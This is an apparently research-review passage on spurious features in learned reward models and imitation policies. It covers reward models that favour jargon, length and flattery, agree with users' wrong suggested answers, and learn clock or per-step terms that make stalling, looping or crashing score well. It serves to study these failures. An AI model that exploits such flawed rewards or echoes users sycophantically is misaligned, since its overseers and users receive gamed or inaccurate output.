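Some causal effects on the score are desirable, since a good reward model should respond to features such as helpfulness. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore asked people to judge the rewritten pairs too. They used double rewriting to vary five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers compared the majority verdicts with the scores of four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a widely used preference dataset.

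Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7%, and they scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5%, while people preferred it in only 20.9%. Disagreement was highest for jargon and vagueness, at more than half of the pairs.

The reward models' tendency to favor structure was the strongest of the five, but here people mostly agreed with them. The models gave the structured version the higher score 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. The two disagreed on only 12.6% of these pairs.

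The reward models favored flattering versions slightly less often than people did, but their rankings differed from people's on 40.6% of individual pairs. Three general-purpose chat models used as judges picked the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because the human judges didn't always agree with one another. On length, an average of 72% of judges sided with the majority, even after the researchers left out ties and three-way splits. Judging the vagueness pairs required technical knowledge, so the researchers did it themselves, and that comparison depends on the views of three people who knew what the study was about.

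Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these tendencies in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response had a list-like structure, it was the preferred one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Yet people rarely liked jargon when nothing else changed, so in the training data it probably accompanied other qualities they did like, as colour accompanied size in the example of the red and blue boxes.

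### What counterfactual training data changed

The researchers made new training pairs to test whether different data would change the scores. They took existing pairs where neither response had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected response, and kept the original preference. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature and trained the reward models further on them. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

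| Feature | Change in how often the version with more of the feature scored higher | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

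Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance. Disagreement may have increased for structure and flattery, which would make sense because the original models didn't favour either feature more than people did.

The design of the new pairs also encourages overcorrection. The added feature appears only in the losing response, so the model learns to penalize it. In the two-feature example, this pushes the weight on z below zero, although a spurious feature should have zero weight. Teaching a model to ignore jargon would also require pairs where the better response contains it.

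### Length bias in newer models

Reward models from 2025 illustrate overcorrection. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four at or near the top of a current leaderboard and one older. For each school maths problem in a set, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length (171 words on average), and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words on average). A model that judges correctness should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or wordy.

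None of the five did. The older model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones of similar length, yet it usually picked the right answer when that answer was longer. Several of the newer models instead did worse when the correct answer was wordy. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suspect that this introduced a preference for short ones. The researchers rewrote each answer only once, so some of the effect could come from other changes, such as clumsier explanations.

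The newer models' scores also seem less closely tied to length overall. Across all five reward models, the average size of the correlation between length and score, among responses to the same prompt, was 0.10. Singhal and colleagues found 0.55 to 0.72 in their standard models, but with different prompts and response generators, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

Surface features other than length also mattered. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored wrong answers higher when stated directly than when hedged. The writing styles of particular language models had smaller effects, with correlations with the score that averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual styles.

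### When people really do want length or structure

Some of these features may not be spurious. A person may want a longer answer because it covers more, or a list because it is easier to scan. Singhal and colleagues accept that optimizing for length may be legitimate when length reflects how informative an answer is. If a labeler values length for its own sake, then length is by definition a causal feature.

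The most direct way to check whether a preference for a feature is spurious is to ask people to judge pairs that differ only in that feature. By that standard, the preference for structure in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues looks mostly real, while much of the preference for jargon looks spurious. However, the people who judged the rewritten pairs were not the ones who labelled the training data, and the two groups may have had different tastes. The results are also averages over particular questions, and a preference may vary with the question. For example, someone may want a list of packing suggestions but not a list of reasons to forgive a friend.

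Human taste matters less when correctness is the agreed standard. If a reward model scores a wrong answer to a maths problem higher because it is short, that is an error, whatever the model's labelers thought of long answers. This is why Fein and colleagues used problems with known answers. Such problems provide less evidence about open-ended requests, where much of the disagreement about style arises.

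A third kind of evidence comes from pairs of responses where the feature conflicts with human preference. *BiasReducer* (2026) collected 1,000 such pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot responses. In these pairs, people preferred the shorter or less formatted response. The responses are unaltered, so rewriting can't have distorted them. But a model that always prefers short, plain text would do very well on this test, so the test also needs pairs where people preferred the longer response.

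Results on cases of that second kind show that treating length as purely spurious can make a reward model worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes 2025 experiments by Bu and colleagues with two methods, one that balanced the training data by length and one that separated length from the rest of the score. Both weakened the link between length and score, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. Length apparently carried some information about what people wanted, at least for those prompts.

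Flattery is a slightly different problem. If labelers reward flattery because they enjoy it, a reward model that scores flattering responses higher has learned their standard correctly. The problem is the use of that standard, so better causal inference wouldn't fix it. Flattery is a spurious feature only if the labels are meant to measure something else, such as accuracy, and flattery merely occurred alongside it.

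### Removing or altering the context

The experiments so far changed the response, but a text reward model also receives the prompt and, when it scores a long solution, the earlier steps. If each step is an action in a trajectory, the question and the earlier steps are its history. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much this context matters in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* by removing or changing parts of it. Their reward models learned from labels that marked maths solutions or steps as correct or incorrect, not from human preferences, so this evidence comes from a related kind of model.

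The researchers first measured how much each change moved the score. Removing the question had the smallest effect, smaller even than changing the numbers in it. Removing all the working and leaving only the final answer had the largest effect.

They then had a language model write several solutions to each problem, had the reward model choose one, and checked whether the chosen solution's answer was correct. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of maths problems. In the first column, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 16 solutions per problem. In the other two, a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote eight. Those two columns differ in whether the reward model learned from labels for whole solutions or for individual steps.

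| Input to the reward model | Qwen solutions | Llama solutions, whole-solution labels | Llama solutions, step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection by a reward model | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Full question and solution | 66.5% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Question removed | 66.1% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| First half of the steps removed | 65.5% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Second half of the steps removed | 64.6% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
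| A different question in its place | 65.4% | 24.0% | 23.2% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the reward models mainly score solutions on their consistency and make little use of the question. With the Qwen solutions, removing the question took away only 0.4 points, which seems to support this, but selection had added only 2.1 points, so there was little to lose. With the Llama solutions, selection added 10.4 points in one case and 8.2 in the other, and removing the question took away 3.0 and 1.9 of these, roughly a quarter of the benefit.

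The reward models do use the question when they have one, since replacing it with a different question made them do slightly worse on the Llama solutions than no selection at all. Good performance without a question isn't necessarily a fault, because a solution often repeats the numbers it needs, and a human marker could also find an arithmetic error without seeing the exercise.

The effect of removing earlier steps is harder to interpret. Accuracy fell, which could mean that the models had been using those steps to judge the later ones, or that a solution starting halfway through looked unlike anything in the training data. Deleting the steps both removes information and makes the input less familiar, so this test can't separate the two explanations.

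Fein and colleagues ran a more specific test on reward models of the kind trained on preferences by adding a misleading cue to the context. They selected questions for which a model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added the user's suggested answer to the prompt. The suggestion doesn't change which answer is right, but when it was wrong, the five models still favoured it between 23.7% and 63.3% of the time.

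Agreement with the user doesn't explain all of this. The older model chose the correct answer only 60.2% of the time when the user had suggested it, although it had answered all of these questions correctly without a suggestion. Almost any change to the prompt may have disturbed that model's scores. This explanation fits the newer model from AllenAI, a research institute, less well, since it followed correct suggestions 99.6% of the time and wrong ones 58.3% of the time. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove the influence of the user's opinion from the models' internal calculations, they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without drawbacks such as less agreement with correct ones.

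## Why could access to history add spurious cues, and why could leaving it out do the same?

Xu and colleagues deleted earlier steps from a reward model's input, which shows how much the trained model relies on those steps but not what it would have learned without them. Testing that would require training several reward models on the same comparisons and varying only the history in their input. No such experiment appears to exist for rewards learned from preferences, so this section relies mostly on argument. Parts of the argument are arithmetic, and others draw on experiments with policies. The direct evidence from preference-based reward models mainly concerns episode length.

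### More inputs, more ways to fit the labels

If an agent can make k different observations at each step, there are k^T possible histories of T observations. With ten possible observations, a reward model that receives only the current one has 10 possible inputs, and a model that receives the last ten has 10 billion. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, describe this exponential growth as a coverage problem for robots that imitate an expert. No data collection can cover every possible history, so a policy can come to rely on incidental features of the few it was trained on. The number of possible inputs to a reward model grows in the same way.

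More possible inputs also mean more functions that fit the same labels. Suppose there are M yes/no cues unrelated to the true reward, such as whether the agent turned left at step 7, and each cue favours one of the two trajectories in every comparison, as if by a coin toss. A given cue then agrees with all n labels with probability 1/2^n, so on average M/2^n cues do. With a million irrelevant cues, an average of about 30 would fit all the labels after 15 comparisons, and about 0.001 after 30.

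Each doubling of M therefore requires only one more comparison, which makes chance matches look easy to eliminate. There are three reasons for caution:

- Comparisons that share trajectories are not separate coin tosses. The 780 comparisons in the smallest robot datasets came from 40 trajectories. An irrelevant numerical cue fits all 780 if it happens to rank the 40 trajectories in the right order, which has a probability of 1 in 40!, or about 1/2^159. The 780 comparisons thus eliminate such cues only as well as 159 independent ones would.
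- M can be enormous. With two possible observations and ten steps there are 1,024 histories, and 2^1024 ways of assigning yes or no to them.
- A model can combine cues. Of a million random cues, probably none fits 30 comparisons alone, but a weighted sum of 30 of them almost always can.

However, neural networks tend to learn the simpler of these functions, and the number of simple cues grows much more slowly than the number of histories. For example, each extra step adds only one cue of the form "the agent was in the doorway at step t". The counting argument therefore shows that history makes more errors possible, but not how often training produces them.

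Held-out comparisons also expose chance matches, because a cue that fitted by luck will be right only half the time on new pairs. They don't expose correlations that come from how someone produced the data. If a cue agrees with each label with probability p, it agrees with n independent labels with probability p^n. This quickly approaches zero as n grows if p = 0.5, but stays at 1 for any n if p = 1. The late arrivals in the key task are close to the p = 1 case.

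New data helps if it comes from different behaviour. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (2020) gives an example in which a model must predict reward from one of two features. A random policy rarely reaches one of the states where the features disagree, so the wrong feature gives the lower error on the data it collects. A policy that always takes one particular action does reach that state, and the right feature gives the lower error on its data.

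History is a likely source of spurious correlations because many things change together during a competent agent's episode. As the agent nears its goal, the step count rises, the distance travelled grows and the list of completed subtasks gets longer.

### A clock in the reward

The simplest history feature is the number of elapsed steps, t. Suppose the learned reward at each step is r(s, a) + g(t), where r is the part that depends on the state and action and g depends only on the clock. For a segment that starts at step b and lasts L steps, the clock adds

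g(b) + g(b+1) + … + g(b+L−1).

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two segments' rewards. If both segments start at the same step and have the same length, the clock adds the same amount to each and cancels, so comparing them provides no information about g.

Segments from different parts of an episode do provide information. If g(t) = c·t, the clock contributes c·L·(b_A − b_B) to the difference between segments A and B. With a slope of only 0.002 per step and 25-step segments that start 40 steps apart, the contribution is 2, enough to move a prediction from 50% to 88%. Training will favour a positive slope if people usually prefer the later segment, for instance because the agent is nearer its goal by then.

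Suppose every agent in the training data starts 20 units from its goal and walks straight towards it, one unit per step. The true reward at step t is minus the remaining distance, −(20 − t), which equals t − 20. A reward of t would fit these comparisons just as well, and so would any weighted average of the two. This is the earlier two-feature example, with the time step as the spurious feature.

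The clock's effect depends on whether the policy can change the length of the episode. If every episode has the same number of steps, the clock adds the same total to every policy's return and cannot change their ranking by itself. But the ranking can still be wrong if the model has moved weight from the causal feature to the clock. Suppose walking faster would improve the distance term by 10 over an episode and add an energy penalty of 6, a true gain of 4. If the model has moved half of the distance term's weight to the clock and learned the energy penalty correctly, walking faster has a learned gain of 5 − 6 = −1. If it has moved all of that weight, the best policy under the learned reward is to save energy by standing still.

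If episodes can end early, their length directly affects the learned return. Suppose an agent can reach a goal worth 10 at step 20, which ends the episode. It can also wander until the time limit at step 100 or crash at step 1, both for a true return of 0. The table shows the learned returns when the model adds a constant c to each step.

| Behaviour | c = 0 | c = 0.2 | c = −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
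| Reach the goal at step 20 | 10 | 14 | −2 |
| Wander until step 100 | 0 | 20 | −60 |
| Crash at step 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

A small bonus per step makes wandering the best choice, and a somewhat larger penalty makes crashing the best.

Any Markovian reward model can add a constant like this at every step, without a clock or any history, so an episode's length affects its total score. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't determine the constant. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a grid world with a reward of −1 for each step until the agent reaches a goal. Changing this to +1 leaves every predicted preference the same, but the best policy is now to avoid the goal. In the paper's experiments with episodes of varying length, rewards learned in the standard way from simulated or human preferences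 performed catastrophically unless the researchers added a correction.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the same problem in 90 small grid worlds, with labels generated by a program. If some loop, meaning a path that starts and ends in the same state, has a positive learned reward, the best policy under that reward never finishes, because it can keep repeating the loop to collect more. If every loop has a negative reward, the best policy always finishes. The researchers used this rule to predict whether treating the learned function as a reward would do better or worse than taking the action it scored highest in each state. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the prediction was right in 73 of those 75.

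One partial remedy is to let segments continue past the end of the episode and fix the reward at 0 for every extra step. These steps give the model a reference point for the constant. In the grid worlds, they moved the learned values closer to the correct ones, but not all the way.

Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the length of episodes. They said that the rule for ending an episode, such as a robot falling over, already reveals something about the task. In their robot tasks, they replaced such endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. Knox and colleagues suggest that fixed lengths may be common partly because standard preference learning does so badly without them.

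Using the clock can still do harm when episodes have a fixed length. The argument above applies only when the clock is a separate term added to the reward, but a neural network can also make the reward for a state depend on the time. Suppose a machine can run for either the first 20 steps of a 100-step episode or the last 10, with a true reward of 1 for each step it runs. If the learned reward for running at step t is t/100, the first option has a learned return of 2.1 and the second 9.55. The second option therefore ranks higher, although its true return is half as large. Designers can't simply forbid rewards that combine state and time, because some tasks need them, such as the timer task of Early and colleagues.

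### Cues that a policy can and cannot change

The clock is one case of a more general distinction. If a history feature has the same probabilities under every policy, and the model adds a reward that depends only on that feature, every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount. If a policy can influence the feature, optimization can exploit it.

| History feature | Can the policy change it? | What an added reward for it encourages |
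|---|---|---|
| Elapsed steps, fixed episode length | No | Nothing directly |
| A signal shown before the agent acts | No | Nothing directly |
| Elapsed steps, early endings possible | Yes | Stalling or, if the reward is negative, quitting |
| Whether an event has happened | Yes | Making it happen |
| How many times an event has happened | Yes | Repeating it |

The two features that a policy can't change may still take weight from causal features or combine with them, as the clock did in the examples.

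A reward for something the policy can change isn't always harmful either. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to make learning faster. They proved that one form of extra reward never changes which policy is best. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

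F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. When these rewards are added up over T steps, every intermediate potential cancels, leaving γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). The policy has no influence on the starting state s_0. The first term approaches zero in an endless task with γ below 1, and it is exactly zero if the final state has a potential of 0.

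If γ = 1 and the potential is 5 inside a zone and 0 everywhere else, an agent gains 5 by entering the zone and loses 5 by leaving it, so walking in and out gains nothing. A learned reward that gave 5 for each entry but subtracted nothing for leaving would let the agent collect reward by walking in and out repeatedly. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a well-known case of this mistake, in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle went round in circles to collect reward.

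The potential can also depend on history. Devlin and Kudenko extended the result in 2012 to potentials that change with time, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends it to potentials that depend on all the states visited so far. Bahrpeyma adds in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the state must then include the time or the relevant history.

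A separate clock term in an episode of fixed length T has exactly this form. Set the potential at step t to minus the discounted sum of all the clock rewards still to come:

Φ(t) = −[g(t) + γg(t+1) + … + γ^(T−1−t)·g(T−1)], with Φ(T) = 0.

Then γΦ(t+1) − Φ(t) = g(t), so the clock can't change the best policy. But if the agent can end the episode early, it may stop at a step where the potential isn't zero. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) identifies the same problem for shaping in general. The agent's actions influence where the episode ends, and therefore the final potential. If that potential isn't zero, shaping can change the best policy.

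Preference learning doesn't guarantee that a spurious cue takes this harmless form, but some labels may lead to it. Suppose people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its actions fell short of the best ones available. *Learning Optimal Advantage* shows that a model that learned this perfectly would have the same best policies as the true reward. The learned reward equals the true reward plus a shaping term whose potential at each state is the best return still possible from there. So if people prefer later segments because the agent made good progress in them, the model may learn a harmless reward for progress, but it may also learn the clock if the clock fits the same labels.

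Converting a finished reward into the harmless form is not straightforward. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) discusses a general conversion method published in 2015. A later proof showed that the method preserves the best first action but not necessarily the best actions after that.

### What happens when the past is missing

Including history can help when the labels depend on it. If the model doesn't receive the relevant part of the history, it can reduce the resulting error only by using features of its input that correlate with that part.

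Suppose the key in the key task lies to the left of the treasure zone, so most agents that have fetched it enter from the left, and agents with the key make 90% of visits to the left edge but only 20% of visits to the right. A model that receives only the agent's position can at best learn the approximate average reward at each edge, about 0.9 per step on the left and 0.2 on the right. A policy trained on this reward can go straight to the left edge without the key and get a learned reward of 0.9 per step but a true reward of 0. The spurious cue is which edge the agent is on, and it became useful only because the input didn't show whether the agent had the key.

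Two results with reward models are consistent with this. When Tien and colleagues hid the food's position from a feeding robot's reward model, the model put weight on a joint angle. Models without memory failed on Early and colleagues' history tasks.

The process is easiest to see in policies. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, built a maze where a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals to reach. The agent receives +1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. The signal disappears once the agent moves, so at first the agent has to remember it. But a trained agent takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one, so its location reveals which signal it saw and it no longer needs to remember.

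Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding, because the policy creates the correlation. Under the trained policy, arriving at the green goal always gives +1, since the agent goes there only after a green signal. If someone placed the agent at the green goal regardless of the signal, the reward could be either +1 or −1. The researchers tested whether agents had learned to rely on location by adding ice that made them slide from one path to the other. The agents' performance on the icy maze first rose during training, then fell as they settled on their usual paths.

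In a second task, an agent had to collect a key at the start of a corridor and open a door at the end. The agent could tell from its location whether it should already have the key, and it failed when the researchers started it near the door without the key.

These agents had access to history through a stack of past observations, which was enough to remember the signal or the key, but some still came to rely on location. Providing history therefore makes it possible to learn the right feature but doesn't ensure that agents will learn it, especially when a substitute in the current observation predicts just as well.

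More varied experience helped. DQN, an algorithm that learns from a store of past experience, did well on the icy maze when the store held 100,000 steps, but worse when it held only the latest 10,000, which came from similar policies. PPO, which learns only from its current policy, failed in the original setup but kept its performance on the icy maze when random actions replaced 20% of its own. In the key task, random noise was not always enough. These experiments used simple grid worlds and policies that received the true reward. Preference datasets could have the same problem if their trajectories come from a few well-trained policies.

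### The trade-off between omitted and added history

François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017) analyzed both risks together in *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability*. They considered an agent that learns from a fixed dataset and can't observe the full state of its environment. The agent receives only a summary of the history, such as the last few observations. Its loss compared with the best possible policy has two parts.

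The first part is bias, the loss that would remain even with unlimited data because the summary leaves something out. Let ε measure how far the summary's probabilities for the hidden state can differ from those based on the whole history. If rewards are at most R_max, the bias is at most

2εR_max / (1 − γ)³.

A summary that retains everything relevant has ε = 0 and therefore no bias. The second part is overfitting, the additional loss from having limited data. If the summary can take K different values, there are A possible actions, and the data contain n examples of each combination, then with probability at least 1 − δ the overfitting is at most

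(2R_max / (1 − γ)²) × √( ln(2K·A^(1+K) / δ) / (2n) ).

For large K, the logarithm is roughly K·ln A, so this limit grows with the square root of K when n stays the same. But with a fixed amount of data, a larger K leaves fewer examples for each combination. If the examples are spread evenly, the limit grows roughly in proportion to K.

François-Lavet and colleagues tested this on 50 randomly generated problems, each with five possible observations and two actions. The agents received the last one, two or three observations and the actions between them, so K was at most 5, 50 or 500. The datasets had from 2 to 5,000 trajectories of 100 steps each. With few trajectories, the shortest history gave the best policies, and the best length increased with more data. Agents that used neural networks overfitted less, but they still overfitted more with longer histories.

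The analysis can't settle the question for reward models. Its agents observed rewards directly, and the researchers describe their bounds as loose. They also assumed that the policy collecting the data has some chance of taking every action after every history, so with enough data every combination appears and overfitting disappears. But the most damaging correlations in preference data come from combinations that never appear, such as an early arrival with the key.

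The trade-off also depends on how the history is represented. In the key task, a single yes/no flag contains everything relevant about the past, however long the episode. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, represent more complicated histories with a machine that moves between a fixed number of memory states. In their example, an agent finds a treasure map, hires a guide or buys equipment, collects the treasure and sells it. The reward for each event depends on which events came before, but the machine needs only a few memory states to track them. A good summary of the history can therefore keep both ε and K small, as long as someone knows what to remember or the model learns it correctly.

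### What an experiment would have to vary

To weigh the two effects, an experiment would need one set of tasks where the labels depend on the past and a matching set where they don't. For each task, researchers could train reward models on the same trajectories and comparisons with three different inputs:

- the current state only
- the current state and the one fact about the past that matters in the first set of tasks, such as whether the agent has the key
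- the current state and the full history, including the step count.

When the labels depend on the past, comparing the first two inputs measures how much leaving out relevant history hurts performance, and comparing the last two measures how much adding irrelevant history does. Comparing only the first and last would mix the two effects, which could cancel. When the labels don't depend on the past, history can't add causal information, so any drop in performance from including it comes from spurious cues or from the larger input. Adding the same number of random inputs instead of history would help separate those two explanations.

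The researchers would also have to vary the amount of data and how strongly the history cues correlate with the causal features. More comparisons from the same source should remove chance correlations but not systematic ones. They would also need one condition with fixed-length episodes and another where episodes can end early. When episodes can end early, every reward model would need the same reference point for its constant, or differences in that constant could be mistaken for an effect of the clock.

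Every policy should receive the full history, whatever its reward model receives, because a policy that can't remember the key may fail even with a perfect reward. The researchers would also have to measure the trained policies' true return, and test the reward models' accuracy separately on ordinary held-out comparisons and on held-out comparisons where the history cue and the causal feature predict different preferences.

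## What did imitation learning find when policies were given history?

Researchers have run experiments close to this design on policies that learn by imitating an expert, either a person or a well-trained policy, from demonstrations of a task. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains the new policy to predict the expert's action from the observation at each recorded step. Like reward learning, it fits a function to a fixed set of recordings, and the function later has to handle behaviour that the recordings may not contain. Several groups have trained the same network on the same demonstrations with and without information about the past, then measured both its held-out error and its task performance.

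### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a well-known example. Two networks learn to drive from camera images of the road and the dashboard, but the dashboard is covered in one network's images. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Drivers brake for many frames in a row, so the light predicts braking very well in the recordings. The network whose images include the light may learn to brake only when the light is on. If it does, the car won't stop for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the network brakes.

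The car is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two control tasks and three Atari games. For each, they compared policies that received the expert's previous action as an extra input with policies that didn't. In the games, the previous action appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. In the control tasks, the policies that didn't receive it got random noise instead, to keep the inputs the same size. All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but those that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, adding the previous action lowered both the held-out error and the score.

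The researchers also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V, where the history was the car's past positions.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prediction error (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions (lower is better) | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions (lower is better) | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

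The policy without history did better on all three driving measures, although its held-out error was higher. The spread in collisions is too wide for the collision row to be strong evidence on its own.

To fix this problem, de Haan and colleagues tried to find out which inputs cause the expert's actions. Each of n inputs either is a cause or isn't, so there are 2^n possible causal graphs. They trained a single network with randomly chosen inputs masked and gave it the mask as an extra input, so that it could act according to any of the graphs. To choose a graph, they ran the policy with different masks, recorded the total reward of each run, and used linear regression to estimate how much each input raised or lowered the reward. They also tried asking the expert what to do in the states where the masked policies disagreed most.

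In the control tasks, tens of runs were enough to identify the right inputs. In the games, the method improved all three policies and, in two of them, removed the harm done by the previous action, but querying the expert didn't work. The method needs causes and nuisance features to be separate inputs. When the researchers mixed the inputs of one control task, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

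### The copycat problem

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that many reported cases of causal confusion in imitation share a spurious feature, the expert's previous action. They expect trouble when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can infer the previous action from past observations. Suppose a recording shows a driver waiting at a red light and then setting off. Repeating the previous action is correct at every step except the one where the light turns green. A policy that learned this rule would have a very low error but would never set off.

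The researchers looked for copying of previous actions in six simulated robots whose policies received joint positions but not velocities. Adding the previous frame to the input helps because the change between frames indicates velocity, but the two frames also reveal the previous action. The researchers trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its last nine actions. In all six tasks, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, with a prediction error about 3 times smaller in HalfCheetah, 8 times smaller in Hopper and nearly 40 times smaller in Humanoid. Some HalfCheetah robots never started moving.

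| Task | Reward with one frame | Reward with two frames | Two frames, copying discouraged | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

The second frame raised the average reward in five of the six tasks, so these results don't show that history does more harm than good. The gain in Hopper, however, is smaller than the variation between runs. Discouraging copying improved all six policies, which suggests that they had been losing much of the benefit of history by copying.

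To discourage copying, Wen and colleagues trained a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to make this difficult. Because consecutive actions are similar, removing all information about the previous action would also remove useful information. They therefore gave the second network the correct next action too, so the policy had to remove only the information about the previous action that the next action didn't already provide. The full method also penalized the total amount of information in the features.

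In Hopper, the version without that extra penalty earned more than twice the reward of ordinary cloning (683 against 293), even though its held-out error was about ten times as large (9.48 × 10⁻³ against 0.89 × 10⁻³).

### Tasks that need memory

In the experiments so far, history was either redundant or useful mainly for estimating velocity. Mark and colleagues designed tasks that a policy can't reliably solve from the current frame. In one simulated task, a robot has to enter the password 1112134 on a grid of buttons. If it has just pressed 1, the next digit could be 1, 2 or 3, depending on how many buttons it has pressed. In another, the robot has to put exactly two lemons in a bowl, where they become invisible, and then press a button.

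Giving the policy a window of past frames worked fairly well in simulation. The researchers attribute this partly to action chunks, sequences of future actions that the policy predicts together. They compared chunks of 50 actions with chunks of 10 on the password task. After training, they fitted a classifier to predict how many buttons the robot had pressed from the policy's internal features. The classifier did well on new expert demonstrations for both chunk lengths, but on the policy's own runs its error was 2.9 times as large with long chunks and 7.2 times as large with short ones.

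Shorter action chunks also made the policy much worse at the task, but had little effect on an "oracle" policy that received the correct button count as input. Training on chunks of 50 actions but carrying out only 10 at a time still worked much better than training on chunks of 10, so the benefit of longer chunks came largely from what the policy learned to predict. This is probably because incidental cues such as the last movement predict the next few actions well but later actions poorly.

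The researchers then directly trained the policy's image encoder, which turns images into features, to predict the correct button count. This made the count more accurate on new expert demonstrations, but on the policy's own runs, accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, close to the roughly 14% expected from guessing among seven possible counts. The share of buttons pressed in the right order fell from 55.5% to 19.0%.

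Mark and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is coverage of histories, not the architecture or the training objective. Expert demonstrations contain few mistakes and recoveries, so even features that correctly track progress in the demonstrations can fail after the robot's first mistake. The button-count result supports this, but it doesn't show that coverage is the only problem. Chunk length, which is part of the training objective, made a large difference. Freezing the image encoder instead of training it with the rest of the policy also lowered success from 55.5% to 43.5%.

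A test with more data supports the coverage explanation more directly. On a task where a real robot swaps two mugs, adding demonstrations at first made the policy with a full window of history worse. With enough demonstrations, that policy matched the paper's proposed method, which needed far less data.

That method, Big Picture Policies (BPP), gives the policy the current frame and a few keyframes, past frames that show important events. Once a second, a general-purpose vision-language model answers a yes/no question written for the task, such as whether a drawer is open. The first frame in each stretch of "yes" answers becomes a keyframe. If one robot misses the sugar twice before getting a spoonful into the coffee and another succeeds on its first try, their full histories differ but their keyframes show the same event. The policy's inputs in new runs therefore look more like its training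 data.

The researchers tested BPP on four tasks with real robots. They compared it with a policy that received only the current frame, one that received a window of past frames, and one that received the same window and also learned to predict its past actions.

| Task | Current frame | Keyframes | Window of past frames | Window, also predicting past actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key in six drawers | 11.1% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
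| Move two handfuls of marshmallows | 40.0% | 65.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Swap two mugs | 0.0% | 60.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% |
| Sort and restack a puzzle | 6.5% | 56.0% | 21.0% | 52.0% |
| Average | 14.4% | 53.6% | 12.8% | 31.8% |

The puzzle row gives the average share of the task completed. Only 2 of 18 attempts with keyframes solved the whole puzzle. The drawer results also come from 18 attempts, so 33.3% is six successes.

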